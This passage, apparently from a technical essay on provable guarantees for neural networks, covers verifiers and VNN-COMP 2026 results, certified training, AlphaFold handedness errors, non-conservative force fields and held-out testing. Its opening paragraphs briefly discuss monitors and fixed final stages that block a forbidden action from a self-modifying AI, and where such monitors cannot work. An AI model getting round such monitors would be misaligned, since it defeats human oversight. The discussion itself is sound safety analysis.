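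This again confuses the lack of a method that works for all systems with the lack of a proof for any one system. Suppose an AI can rewrite everything except a fixed final stage that blocks one specified action. Its behaviour can keep changing indefinitely, and the block will still work after every rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita counts such measures as sacrifices, for example of the system's freedom to modify itself. But as with the instructions to open the safe, blocking the action rules out only unsafe behaviour.

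The block requires a designer who can specify the forbidden action, and a final stage that sees every attempt and can stop it. Amer and colleagues prove that a perfect monitor exists under these conditions. Such a monitor may not exist if the harm lies in the content of a text, such as a program that the AI writes for somebody else to run. The monitor would then have to judge the text before delivering it, and Rice's theorem rules out a method that judges every program correctly.

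## What verification tools achieve, and what verifiable networks give up

Researchers have built practical tools for checking trained networks of fixed size. A *verifier* takes a network and a property, and tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in a stated set or to find an input that violates it. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always reaches the right answer. For example, a verifier that always returns "don't know" is sound but not complete.

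### Three ways to bound a small network

The network

output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

returns the larger of its two inputs. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so does the output. Suppose a verifier has to prove, from the weights alone, that the output never exceeds 1.2.

*Interval bound propagation* computes lower and upper bounds for each unit, one layer at a time. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1. The second does too, and the third always returns 0. The output therefore lies between 0 and 2, which is true but doesn't prove the property. The bound is loose because the intervals don't record that the first two units both depend on x₂. The first can reach 1 only if x₂ is 0, and the second only if x₂ is 1, so they can't both reach 1 at once.

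A *linear relaxation* keeps some of this information by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above (z + 1)/2. Substituting this line for the first unit gives

output ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

If a unit's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). Any line a·z with a between 0 and 1 is a valid lower limit.

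The bound of 1.5 is still too high, so the verifier splits the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the first unit passes on its sum and the output is x₁. Otherwise the first unit returns 0 and the output is x₂. Neither x₁ nor x₂ can exceed 1, which proves the property.

This method is called *branch and bound*. In a larger network, the verifier computes new bounds for each case, discards the cases it has proved and splits the rest. It can split a case by fixing the sign of another unit's sum or by dividing the set of inputs into smaller pieces. Since the problem is NP-complete, the number of cases can still become very large, but tight bounds settle many of them without further splitting.

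α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the two most recent international competitions, runs this method on graphics processors. It adjusts the slopes a by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

Neural networks developed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, became the standard test for verifiers. Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for possible advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict", and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

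In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested their verifier Reluplex on ten properties of these networks. One property is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Researchers later checked four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. In the early work, a check took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

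Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 properties within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Splitting into cases was essential for many of the proofs. SuperSimple, a baseline tool that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits, found only 54 of the 139.

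Even if all ten properties held, they wouldn't prove that the aircraft avoid each other. Each property covers only a stated set of situations, and the networks are only one part of the system that flies the aircraft. The networks also lack some regularities one might expect. In a new benchmark of 50 monotonicity questions about ACAS Xu networks, four tools found counterexamples for all 50.

### The 2026 competition

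The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 *instances*, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 93.8% of the instances, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck settled 92.1%, and PyRAT, in third place, settled 79.4%.

These totals depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Nearly a third of the instances come from SafeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN settled all of these and 90.9% of the rest. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks. The 2025 figures come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

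| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit per instance | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 100% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 64.5% | 80.0% |
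| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 95.6% | 80.0% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 62.5% | 61.5% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 instances for VGGNet16, the largest network, but failed on more than a third of the instances for transformers with about 2,000 times fewer parameters. If the allowed input changes are small, few units may have undecided signs, so even a large network may need few splits. Some of the VGGNet16 properties allow only one pixel to change.

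The transformers were hard to verify even though the designers had kept them small, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and the properties allow changes of only 1/255 of the brightness range. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and such products are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The designers had also removed the pictures that a simple method could verify, so the benchmark contains only the harder cases.

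How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it computes its function. The program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units with undecided signs. On the resulting benchmark, which also includes some of the original networks, SuperSimple settled 43% of instances and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. Another benchmark turns logic puzzles into ReLU networks, as in the proof that checking is NP-complete. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 switches.

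α,β-CROWN's overall share was slightly higher in 2025, at 95.4% of 2,699 instances. This doesn't mean that the tool got worse, because the 2026 main track included several benchmarks that had been outside it the year before, among them the transformers. The individual instances also differ from year to year, so a change of one percentage point means little. The improvement on CIFAR-100 is probably too large to be chance.

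In both years, the tools settled traffic-sign instances only by finding counterexamples and never proved a network robust for any of the pictures.

Current language models are far larger than any of these networks. Qwen3.5-4B, whose compressed fine-tuning was described earlier, is small for a language model, but it has four billion parameters, 29 times as many as VGGNet16 and more than 50,000 times as many as the vision transformers.

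SafeNLP comes closest to verifying language, but it verifies only a small network that runs after a language model. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. The small network then uses these numbers to decide, for example, whether the sentence asks a chatbot if it is human. The verifier checks this network on a box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence. It found a wrongly classified point in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but such a point need not correspond to any actual sentence. A proof for the whole box also doesn't cover a rewording whose numbers fall outside it.

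### When the verifier is wrong

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would have got the same score. The organisers also penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Its transformer results may still be correct, but the score alone is weak evidence of that.

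False proofs have occurred before. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that the verifier Marabou was unsound on the same benchmark because an optimisation program it relied on could miss counterexamples. In 2025, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances. When the organisers allowed for rounding errors of up to a millionth in checking counterexamples, other tools' counterexamples contradicted 19 of these proofs.

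Some tools aren't designed to be sound. SobolBox, for example, estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples, so it can report that a property is proved when it has missed a rare violation.

The organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Users would then have to trust only the checker, as with proof-carrying code. This would be particularly useful for tools like Vibecheck, which was developed in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. Vibecheck came second and received no penalties on the main track, but a clean record in a competition doesn't prove that a verifier is always correct.

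### Training networks that are easy to verify

Ordinary training does not optimize a network for tight bounds. *Certified training* adds the bounds to the training objective. In the simplest version, the training program takes intervals covering all allowed changes to a training image and propagates them through the network, then computes the loss for the worst combination of scores within the resulting intervals.

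Suppose the score for "dog", the correct label, lies between 2.0 and 3.5, and the score for "cat" lies between 0.5 and 2.4. The worst combination is 2.0 for "dog" and 2.4 for "cat", so the bounds don't certify the picture. Perhaps no altered picture produces both scores, but training still changes the weights until the intervals no longer overlap.

Because intervals overestimate the danger, training on them alone restricts the network more than necessary. A later method, MTL-IBP, uses a weighted average of two losses:

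loss = (1 − α)·(loss on the worst change an attack finds) + α·(loss from the interval bounds).

The attack may miss the worst change, so the first loss tends to be too low, while the second is too high. The designer picks α to balance them. After training, a verifier that uses branch and bound can certify many pictures for which interval bounds alone are too loose.

The competition report includes results for networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with this method on CIFAR-10 and describes as state of the art. The networks are standard and wider versions of a convolutional design called CNN-7. A change of 2/255 means that each number in the picture may change by up to 0.8% of its range, and 8/255 means up to 3.1%. α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of the 10,000 test pictures.

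| Allowed change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Pictures left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

The unconstrained ResNet18 that Bazinet and colleagues tested classified 94.16% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The best ordinary accuracy in the table is about 9 points lower at 2/255 and 36 points lower at 8/255. Some of this difference is due to architecture, since CNN-7 is simpler than ResNet18. But most of the drop between 2/255 and 8/255 must come from the stricter requirement, because the architecture is the same at both levels.

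A Lipschitz network can be certified without a verifier, because its margin gives the certified radius directly. This radius is usually a Euclidean distance. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 picture by 2/255 moves the picture a distance of 0.43, and changing every number by 8/255 moves it 1.74. But the 1-Lipschitz network that Brau and colleagues compared with a ResNet had a certified radius of 0.24 for their example picture, which covers a change of only about 1/255 in every number.

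Agarwal and colleagues argue that Lipschitz constraints are especially unsuited to language models. Attention often has to focus sharply on one token among many, and a limit on sensitivity forces it to spread its weight more evenly. The constraint also applies to the numbers that represent words, while the property of interest usually concerns the words themselves. Agarwal and colleagues cite other work for the resulting loss of capability rather than measuring it.

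### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training with linear relaxations often gave lower certified accuracy than training with intervals, even though linear relaxations are tighter and so should restrict the network less. Jovanović and colleagues called this the paradox of certified training and traced it to how the bounds respond to changes in the weights.

Tighter bounds can jump when the weights change only slightly. One common relaxation bounds a ReLU's output from below by either the line 0 or the line z, where z is the ReLU's input, using whichever leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines. If z lies between −1 and 0.99, the lower line is 0, so the lower limit on the output is 0. If a small change in the weights raises the upper end of that range to 1.01, the lower line becomes z and the lower limit drops to −1. Training relies on gradients, which do not capture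 such jumps. Interval bounds barely move under the same change, because the lower limit stays at 0 and the upper limit rises from 0.99 to 1.01.

Linear relaxations are also generally more sensitive to the weights. The slope of each upper line depends on the limits for that unit, which depend on all the earlier layers, and the slopes multiply from layer to layer. A training step that should improve the bound can therefore easily make it worse.

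Training with intervals has a different drawback. Suppose two hidden units compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the output is their sum, 2x₁. For inputs between −1 and 1, the output lies between −2 and 2, but intervals give −4 to 4 because they bound each unit separately, so x₂ doesn't cancel out. Training on intervals discourages such cancellations, which makes the final bounds tight but also steers training away from useful functions that rely on cancellation.

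The paradox seems to be an optimisation problem rather than a reason to prefer loose bounds. Balauca and colleagues (2024) smoothed out the jumps in the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights. In many of their experiments, tighter relaxations then outperformed earlier methods on the same architecture.

### What simple bounds cannot capture

Some looseness remains no matter how well training works. A *single-neuron relaxation* encloses each unit separately, using only the limits on that unit's own sum. For the network that returns the larger of two inputs, the best bound from any such relaxation is the 1.5 found above. When both inputs are 1, the first unit's sum is 0, but the relaxation allows the unit to return anything up to 0.5.

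We can make the bound for the whole box exact by adding a unit that caps the output at 1, which doesn't change the function for inputs between 0 and 1. But if both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, the cap has no effect, and the bound is 0.75 instead of 0.5. Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that single-neuron relaxations are inexact on some box for every ReLU network that computes the maximum exactly, however large the network is.

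Interval analysis is weaker still. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

These theorems concern exact bounds, and approximation is easier. In the monotone networks with non-negative weights described earlier, every unit takes its extreme values at the same two corners of a box, so interval bounds are exact. Such a network can't compute the maximum of x₁ and x₂ exactly, because it can't bend along the rising line x₁ = x₂, but it can follow that line in small steps. More generally, Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as we like and has nearly exact interval bounds. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the network is small or that training can find it.

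### Whether the lost accuracy is inherent

For some sources of data, no method can avoid losing accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues give an example, shown here with made-up numbers. Each input has one reliable coordinate, which matches the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and a thousand weak ones. Each weak coordinate is 0.1 times the label, plus random noise with standard deviation 1. Averaging the weak coordinates gives the right label about 99.9% of the time.

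Now suppose an attacker can change every coordinate by up to 0.2. The attacker can then make the faint coordinates of one class look exactly like those of the other. A classifier that resists the attack can't use the faint coordinates, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

Robustness and accuracy also conflict if two pictures with different correct labels are almost identical. This doesn't seem to happen in CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues (2020) found that any two of its pictures with different labels differ by at least about 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing both pictures by 8/255 would close only 0.063 of that gap. A function that gives every picture the label of the closest known example would therefore be both correct and robust on all the known examples, but it does badly on new pictures. A robust function that also generalises may need more data or a much larger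 network.

Much of the loss seems to come from present methods, because networks trained to resist attacks, without any proof of robustness, score much higher. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained a network that had about 94% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and still classified about 74% of pictures correctly under strong standard attacks of size 8/255. The certified networks reach about 57% ordinary accuracy and 35% certified accuracy. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the attack-trained network was far larger and its training included many artificially generated pictures. Stronger attacks might also lower the 74%. But if the network is even roughly as robust as it appears, high accuracy and robustness are compatible on these pictures, but we lack a way to prove that such a network is robust.

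The wide CNN-7 shows how hard it is to separate a network's limits from the verifier's. At 2/255, widening the network raised ordinary accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered certified accuracy by 5.8, but it also more than doubled the number of pictures the verifier left undecided. If the verifier could prove all of those pictures robust, certified accuracy would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one, so the wide network may be more robust.

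## Performance gained and guarantees lost when built-in structure is removed

Designers who use certified training accept lower accuracy in return for proofs. Many others have removed restrictions from their networks to improve performance. The best-known argument for doing so is in *The Bitter Lesson*, where the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit more computation eventually outperform the alternatives by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He says designers should leave the system to discover such things as symmetries, space and objects.

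Removing a restriction enlarges the hypothesis class, so a property that was guaranteed for every function in the class may no longer be. The trained network may still satisfy the property closely enough for practical purposes, or may violate it often. In some cases the restricted network also performs better than the unrestricted one, so keeping the restriction involves no trade-off.

### Protein structure

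A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold programs predict that shape. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, which treats the backbone of each amino acid as a small rigid piece that the network can move and rotate but can't deform. The network attaches the remaining atoms by setting angles, while the program fixes the bond lengths.

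This design guarantees the *handedness* of every amino acid. A carbon atom with four different groups attached has two possible arrangements, which are mirror images like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins almost always use the one called L. No rotation turns one arrangement into the other, so AlphaFold 2 can't produce the mirror form, D, whatever its weights.

The module that places the pieces is also equivariant. Its attention uses distances between points attached to the amino acids, and these distances don't change when the whole protein rotates. The module also expresses each movement relative to the piece being moved.

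The guarantee doesn't cover the joints between pieces. Jumper and colleagues left the joints free so that the network could refine all parts of the chain at once, but the network often broke the chain as it did so. Late in training, they added a penalty for these breaks, and a separate physics program repaired the remaining faults. The repair didn't improve the accuracy scores. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

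AlphaFold 3 drops the rigid pieces and the equivariant layers. It starts from random atom positions and repeatedly removes noise until a structure remains (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). The developers randomly rotated and shifted the training examples instead of building these symmetries into the model. One reason for the change was that pieces designed for amino acids don't fit drugs, DNA or sugars, which AlphaFold 3 also models. The developers had also found that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced accuracy only modestly.

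AlphaFold 3 handles nearly all the types of molecule in the main public database of protein structures. One test, PoseBusters, contains 428 proteins, each with a *ligand*, a smaller molecule that binds to it. A prediction succeeds if it places the ligand within 2 ångströms of its true position on average. According to the European Bioinformatics Institute, EMBL-EBI, AlphaFold 3 succeeds in 76% of cases. The older program Vina succeeds in about 52%, even though it receives the protein's measured structure. AlphaFold 3 also predicts contacts between proteins more accurately than its predecessor, especially for antibodies, although the best antibody results took 1,000 runs with different random seeds.

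These gains can't be attributed to removing built-in structure alone, because AlphaFold 3 also had a different main network, different training data and a new way of generating molecular structures. The clearest benefit of the general format is that one program can accept many kinds of molecule.

### Wrong-handed molecules

Abramson and colleagues report that 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's PoseBusters predictions, or about 19 of 428, had the wrong handedness, even though the network received reference structures with the correct handedness as input. The program also generated 25 candidates for each complex and divided a candidate's score by 100 if the ligand had the wrong handedness or overlapped the protein. A wrong-handed candidate could therefore normally be selected only if all 25 had one of these faults.

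Some predictions also contain overlapping atoms, and in extreme cases one whole protein chain lies on top of another. Penalising overlaps when choosing among candidates reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Almost all the remaining cases are large complexes of proteins with DNA or RNA.

Other molecules have much higher error rates. In *Physical Implausibility of Carbohydrate Ligands in Results of Deep Learning-Based Cofolding Methods*, Luthfi, Simpkin and colleagues (2026) inspected 900 AlphaFold 3 models of 15 sugar chains by hand and found errors in 85.8%. Most of the errors involved handedness, but 15.2% of the models had false double bonds and 3.9% had flattened rings. A chain of four sugars can have 20 carbon atoms whose handedness matters, so the program has many chances to make a mistake. If each atom had an independent 9% chance of being wrong, about 85% of such chains would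 contain at least one error.

Luthfi and colleagues cite a larger study that found wrong handedness in 30–40% of small-molecule ligands but rarely in amino acids. So for ordinary proteins, AlphaFold 3 seems to have learned to get handedness right almost as reliably as AlphaFold 2, which guaranteed it. It does much worse on rarer molecules such as sugars, which appear in only about 5.7% of the structures in the database.

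Chemists also make proteins from D amino acids, partly because digestive enzymes break them down less easily. *Mirror-Peptidizer* cites an average handedness error of 51% for AlphaFold 3 on short chains of this kind, no better than guessing. *HighRes_Builder* found that AlphaFold 3 consistently turned D amino acids into L ones. Chemists want the output's handedness to match the input's. AlphaFold 2's guarantee wouldn't have helped, because it ensures this match only by excluding D amino acids and making every amino acid L.

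Newer programs have not solved the problem. Goddard and Croll (2026) report that AlphaFold 3 and the later programs OpenFold 3 and Boltz 2 predict shapes with the wrong bonds or handedness for more than half of ligands. In one example, AlphaFold 3 flattened the ring of cyclohexane into that of benzene, a different substance.

One remedy is to add physical constraints while the program generates a structure. *Improving Stereochemical Limitations in Protein-Ligand Complex Structure Prediction* proposes one such method, and the program Boltz-1x uses another. In tests by Luthfi and colleagues, Boltz-1x got 77.4% of the sugar models right and reduced handedness errors to 1%, but the share of models with badly shaped sugar units rose from 0.9% to 22.1%. A different input format for AlphaFold 3, which specifies how the sugars connect, produced no handedness errors in 13 of the chains but deleted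 an oxygen atom from the end of every one.

### Forces that conserve energy

To simulate a liquid or a crystal, a program computes the force on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny step and repeats this up to millions of times. Computing the forces from quantum mechanics is slow, so many chemists now use neural networks trained on such calculations.

In the older design, the network computes only the potential energy V, a single number that depends on the positions r of all the atoms. The program then obtains the forces f by differentiation:

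f = −∂V/∂r.

Forces of this kind are called *conservative*, because they keep the total energy constant. For atoms with mass m, velocity v and acceleration a, Newton's law says that m·a = f, so

d/dt (½·m·v² + V) = v·(m·a) + v·(∂V/∂r) = v·f − v·f = 0.

The argument holds for every smooth function V, so the designer can certify conservation before training. The certificate doesn't guarantee that V is accurate. Real simulations move in finite steps, so the energy fluctuates slightly, but in a well-designed simulation the error doesn't keep growing.

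Computing forces by differentiating the energy V typically makes each prediction two to three times slower and training about three times slower, so some recent networks predict the forces directly. But most functions that assign a force to every position are not the derivative of any energy. If an energy exists, force component i must change with coordinate j at the same rate as component j changes with coordinate i, because both rates are the same second derivative of V.

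A small violation can have large effects. Take a single particle in a plane, held to the centre by a spring, and suppose that a network predicts

force = (−x − 0.01·y, −y + 0.01·x).

The correct force is (−x, −y), so the prediction is off by 1% of the force's size at every point, but the error always pushes anticlockwise. A particle of mass 1 that circles anticlockwise gains about 6.5% in energy on each lap, and after 100 laps it has more than 500 times its original energy. If the network had instead made the spring 1% too stiff, the force would be just as inaccurate, but the energy would stay constant.

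Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, looked for this effect in simulations of water. They measured the violation with λ, which is 0 for conservative forces and 1 for forces with no conservative part. λ is about 0.01 in the spring example, and it was 0.004 for their own direct-force network, 0.015 for a widely used network called ORB and 0.032 for an older design. The violations were relatively larger in how distant atoms influence each other, which matters for slow, collective movements.

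In a simulation of an isolated sample of water, whose temperature should only have fluctuated around 300 kelvin, their own direct-force network heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second). Such simulations often last a thousand picoseconds or more. ORB heated the water about ten times as fast, but nobody had trained it specifically on these data.

In a test by Bigi and colleagues, predicting forces directly was faster, but it lost the guarantee and was also less accurate. They trained the same architecture both ways, and the average force error was 24.8 units with direct forces and 19.4 with forces derived from an energy. They suggest that one reason is that a directly predicted force depends only on the surroundings of one atom, while the derivative of the total energy combines information from the surroundings of many atoms.

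### Repairing the energy drift

Simulations often include a *thermostat*, which adjusts the atoms' speeds to hold the temperature steady. Bigi and colleagues tried a common type that acts on each atom separately. At a weak setting, the water was 12.8 degrees too hot with their direct network and 51 degrees too hot with ORB. The strongest setting kept the temperature error below half a degree, but molecules moved through the liquid about five times more slowly. The simulation therefore had to run longer to explore the same range of arrangements, which cancelled the gain in speed.

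A second thermostat, which rescales all the speeds together, held the average temperature almost perfectly without slowing the molecules much, but hydrogen and oxygen were each at the wrong temperature. With ORB, the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold. With the more accurate network, hydrogen was 4 degrees too cold and oxygen 10 degrees too hot.

The same networks lack other guarantees that matter much less. Directly predicted forces may not add up to zero, which would make an isolated molecule accelerate, but a program can remove the net force from each prediction. The architecture Bigi and colleagues used also doesn't build in rotational symmetry. Such networks learn this symmetry well from rotated examples, and Bigi and colleagues report that the remaining errors have a negligible or easily controlled effect. A user can test the symmetry by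 rotating an input and running the network again.

Energy conservation cannot be taught in a similar way, because it concerns the derivatives of the forces rather than a transformation of the input. Checking it fully at one arrangement of N atoms can take 3N evaluations, or 900 for 100 water molecules.

Bigi and colleagues recommend a hybrid that uses the fast direct forces at every step and corrects them with the conservative ones at every eighth step. Its results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, and it ran only about 20% slower than a simulation with direct forces alone. The steps between corrections use forces that no energy function produces, so the proof above doesn't strictly cover this scheme, and the evidence for its stability is empirical.

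The hybrid also reduces the compute needed for training. Developers can first train a network on direct forces and then fine-tune its energy output so that the derivatives match the true forces. Bigi and colleagues expect the drift to shrink as networks become more accurate, because the true forces are conservative. They also cite Eissler and colleagues (2025), who found that the drift is more pronounced in larger systems.

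### From convolutions to vision transformers

Image recognition went through a similar change earlier. Convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts, but complete convolutional networks are usually only partly equivariant. Most of them downsample the image, for example by keeping every second position, and a one-pixel shift changes which values they keep.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the *vision transformer* in 2020. It cuts an image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, adds a learned code for each patch's position, and lets attention connect any two patches. Shifting the image pairs its patches with different codes, so the architecture no longer guarantees a matching output.

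Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers trained only on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. When they trained the transformers on about 300 million photographs first, the best one reached 88.55% on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a large version of BiT, the convolutional network in the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues. But in 2023, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind matched the transformers with convolutional networks trained using comparable amounts of computation, which suggests that the choice between the two designs makes little difference to accuracy when there is enough data.

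Studies differ on whether larger networks learn symmetries better. Gruver and colleagues (2022) found that larger and more accurate image networks tended to be more equivariant, and that trained transformers could be more equivariant than convolutional networks. *Just a Matter of Scale?* (2022) found that convolutional networks with smaller equivariance errors were generally more accurate. But *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025), which tested changes such as brightness and hue, often found larger networks to be less equivariant, with no consistent trend for vision transformers. These results concern different transformations and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they give no reason to assume that scale alone will make a network learn a symmetry that isn't built in.

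Training a network on transformed examples doesn't always make it equivariant. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) tested networks on pictures in which individual objects had changed size. Training on such pictures helped, but the networks remained far from equivariant, even when training also penalised the equivariance error.

### Does equivariance still help at large scale?

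Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared two transformers on a problem with an exact symmetry. Between three and ten rigid objects fall and collide in a simulated scene, and the network predicts their next positions from their positions at the two previous moments. Rotating, shifting or reflecting the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, changes the answer in the same way. Only one of the transformers had this symmetry built in.

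At every computing budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the equivariant transformer had about half the error of the other. The best achievable errors at budget C fitted the curves

ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268
equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236.

According to the first formula, the ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. If the formulas were exact, the curves would cross at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget tested. But the exponents are uncertain enough that the true curves might never cross.

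The equivariant network's advantage is less clear in practice, because Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations. Two networks with the same count could differ in training time by a factor of ten, and the equivariant one used the hardware less efficiently. A less specialised design can therefore train faster because engineers have optimised it better.

The equivariant transformer's advantage was much larger with little training data. The ordinary transformer caught up when it trained for thousands of passes over the data, with a new random rotation, shift or reflection of each example on each pass. When training used each example only once, these transformations made no difference, and the equivariant transformer kept its lead.

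Brehmer and colleagues studied only one problem, at compute budgets about a million times smaller than those of the largest language models of 2024. They also did not test removing all built-in structure, since both transformers ignored the order of the inputs and were built to move each object as a rigid whole. Enforcing rigidity had substantially improved performance in early tests.

Building in a symmetry can also reduce performance when the symmetry holds for the problem in general but not for the training examples. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) trains networks to draw random samples from probability distributions. The version with a built-in symmetry under rescaling did better than the unrestricted version on new families of distributions, but somewhat worse on the family used for training. The paper suggests that the unrestricted version learns the typical scale of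 its training family, which improves its results on that family but worsens them on others.

### Critics of the bitter lesson

In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks (2019) replied to Sutton that convolutional networks, one of deep learning's great successes, rely on the human insight that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Vision transformers have since weakened this example, because they learn to recognise objects in any position without convolutions. However, they needed hundreds of millions of images to outperform convolutional networks, and people still chose the patches and position encodings.

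The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods keep winning, but asks which problems this is true for and what to do about the rest. The cases above suggest part of an answer. General networks did well where data were plentiful or where designers could generate more by transforming examples. They did badly on rare molecules and on energy conservation, which networks cannot learn from transformed inputs.

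Sutton's argument is also about performance. A program that plays chess or recognises speech is judged by its results, so a guarantee is useful only if it improves them. Someone who needs a simulation to conserve energy builds that property in because they need the guarantee itself. More computation may make violations rarer, but a low measured rate doesn't prove that violations can't occur.

### Why a learned property is not a certificate

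If a network passes all of 10,000 independent random tests of some property, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.03% of inputs from the same source. A simulation that evaluates the network a million times could still contain about 300 failures. The bound also doesn't apply to inputs from other sources, as AlphaFold 3's results on amino acids and sugars illustrate.

Measuring the size of violations instead of counting them has the same limitation. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) uses a relative equivariance error, which makes networks easier to compare because it doesn't change when a layer's weights or input are rescaled. But a small average over test inputs is not a certificate, and even a proven limit on the error at every input may not be enough if the function is applied repeatedly. In the spring example, the error is provably 1% of the force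 everywhere, but the energy still grows without limit.

Sometimes a designer can keep a general network and restore the exact property with a fixed final step. Let f be any image classifier and let g turn a square picture by a quarter turn. The average

F(x) = ( f(x) + f(g·x) + f(g²·x) + f(g³·x) ) / 4

is exactly invariant to quarter turns, because turning the picture only changes the order of the four terms. This costs four evaluations instead of one. It also restricts the hypothesis class again, since the complete system can now compute only invariant functions. Subtracting the total force from a molecule works in the same way.

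Energy conservation is harder to restore. Bigi and colleagues adjusted the atoms' speeds to keep the total energy, as computed by a separate model, constant. This stopped the runaway heating, but the simulated movements still contained large errors.

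## Certificates obtained after training

After training, only one function remains to be certified, and some guarantees about it are equally strong however large the hypothesis class was. Formal verifiers can provide such guarantees for small networks. Some other methods work for networks of any size, but they certify averages or simple rules rather than general worst-case behaviour.

### Testing on fresh examples

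Suppose a developer sets aside 10,000 labelled examples, trains on other data and then runs the finished function on the 10,000. The function doesn't depend on these examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly, without a union bound. With 95% confidence, the measured error is within

√( ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 10,000) ) ≈ 0.0136,

or about 1.4 percentage points, of the expected error. For a class whose functions take ten billion bits each to describe, the union bound would give a gap of about 59,000 percentage points with the same number of examples.

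The test examples must be drawn independently from the same source as the inputs on which people will use the function, and they must play no part in choosing it. If the developer trains 1,000 networks and picks the one with the lowest test error, the union bound applies again, but only to these 1,000 functions, and the margin grows from 1.4 percentage points to 2.3.

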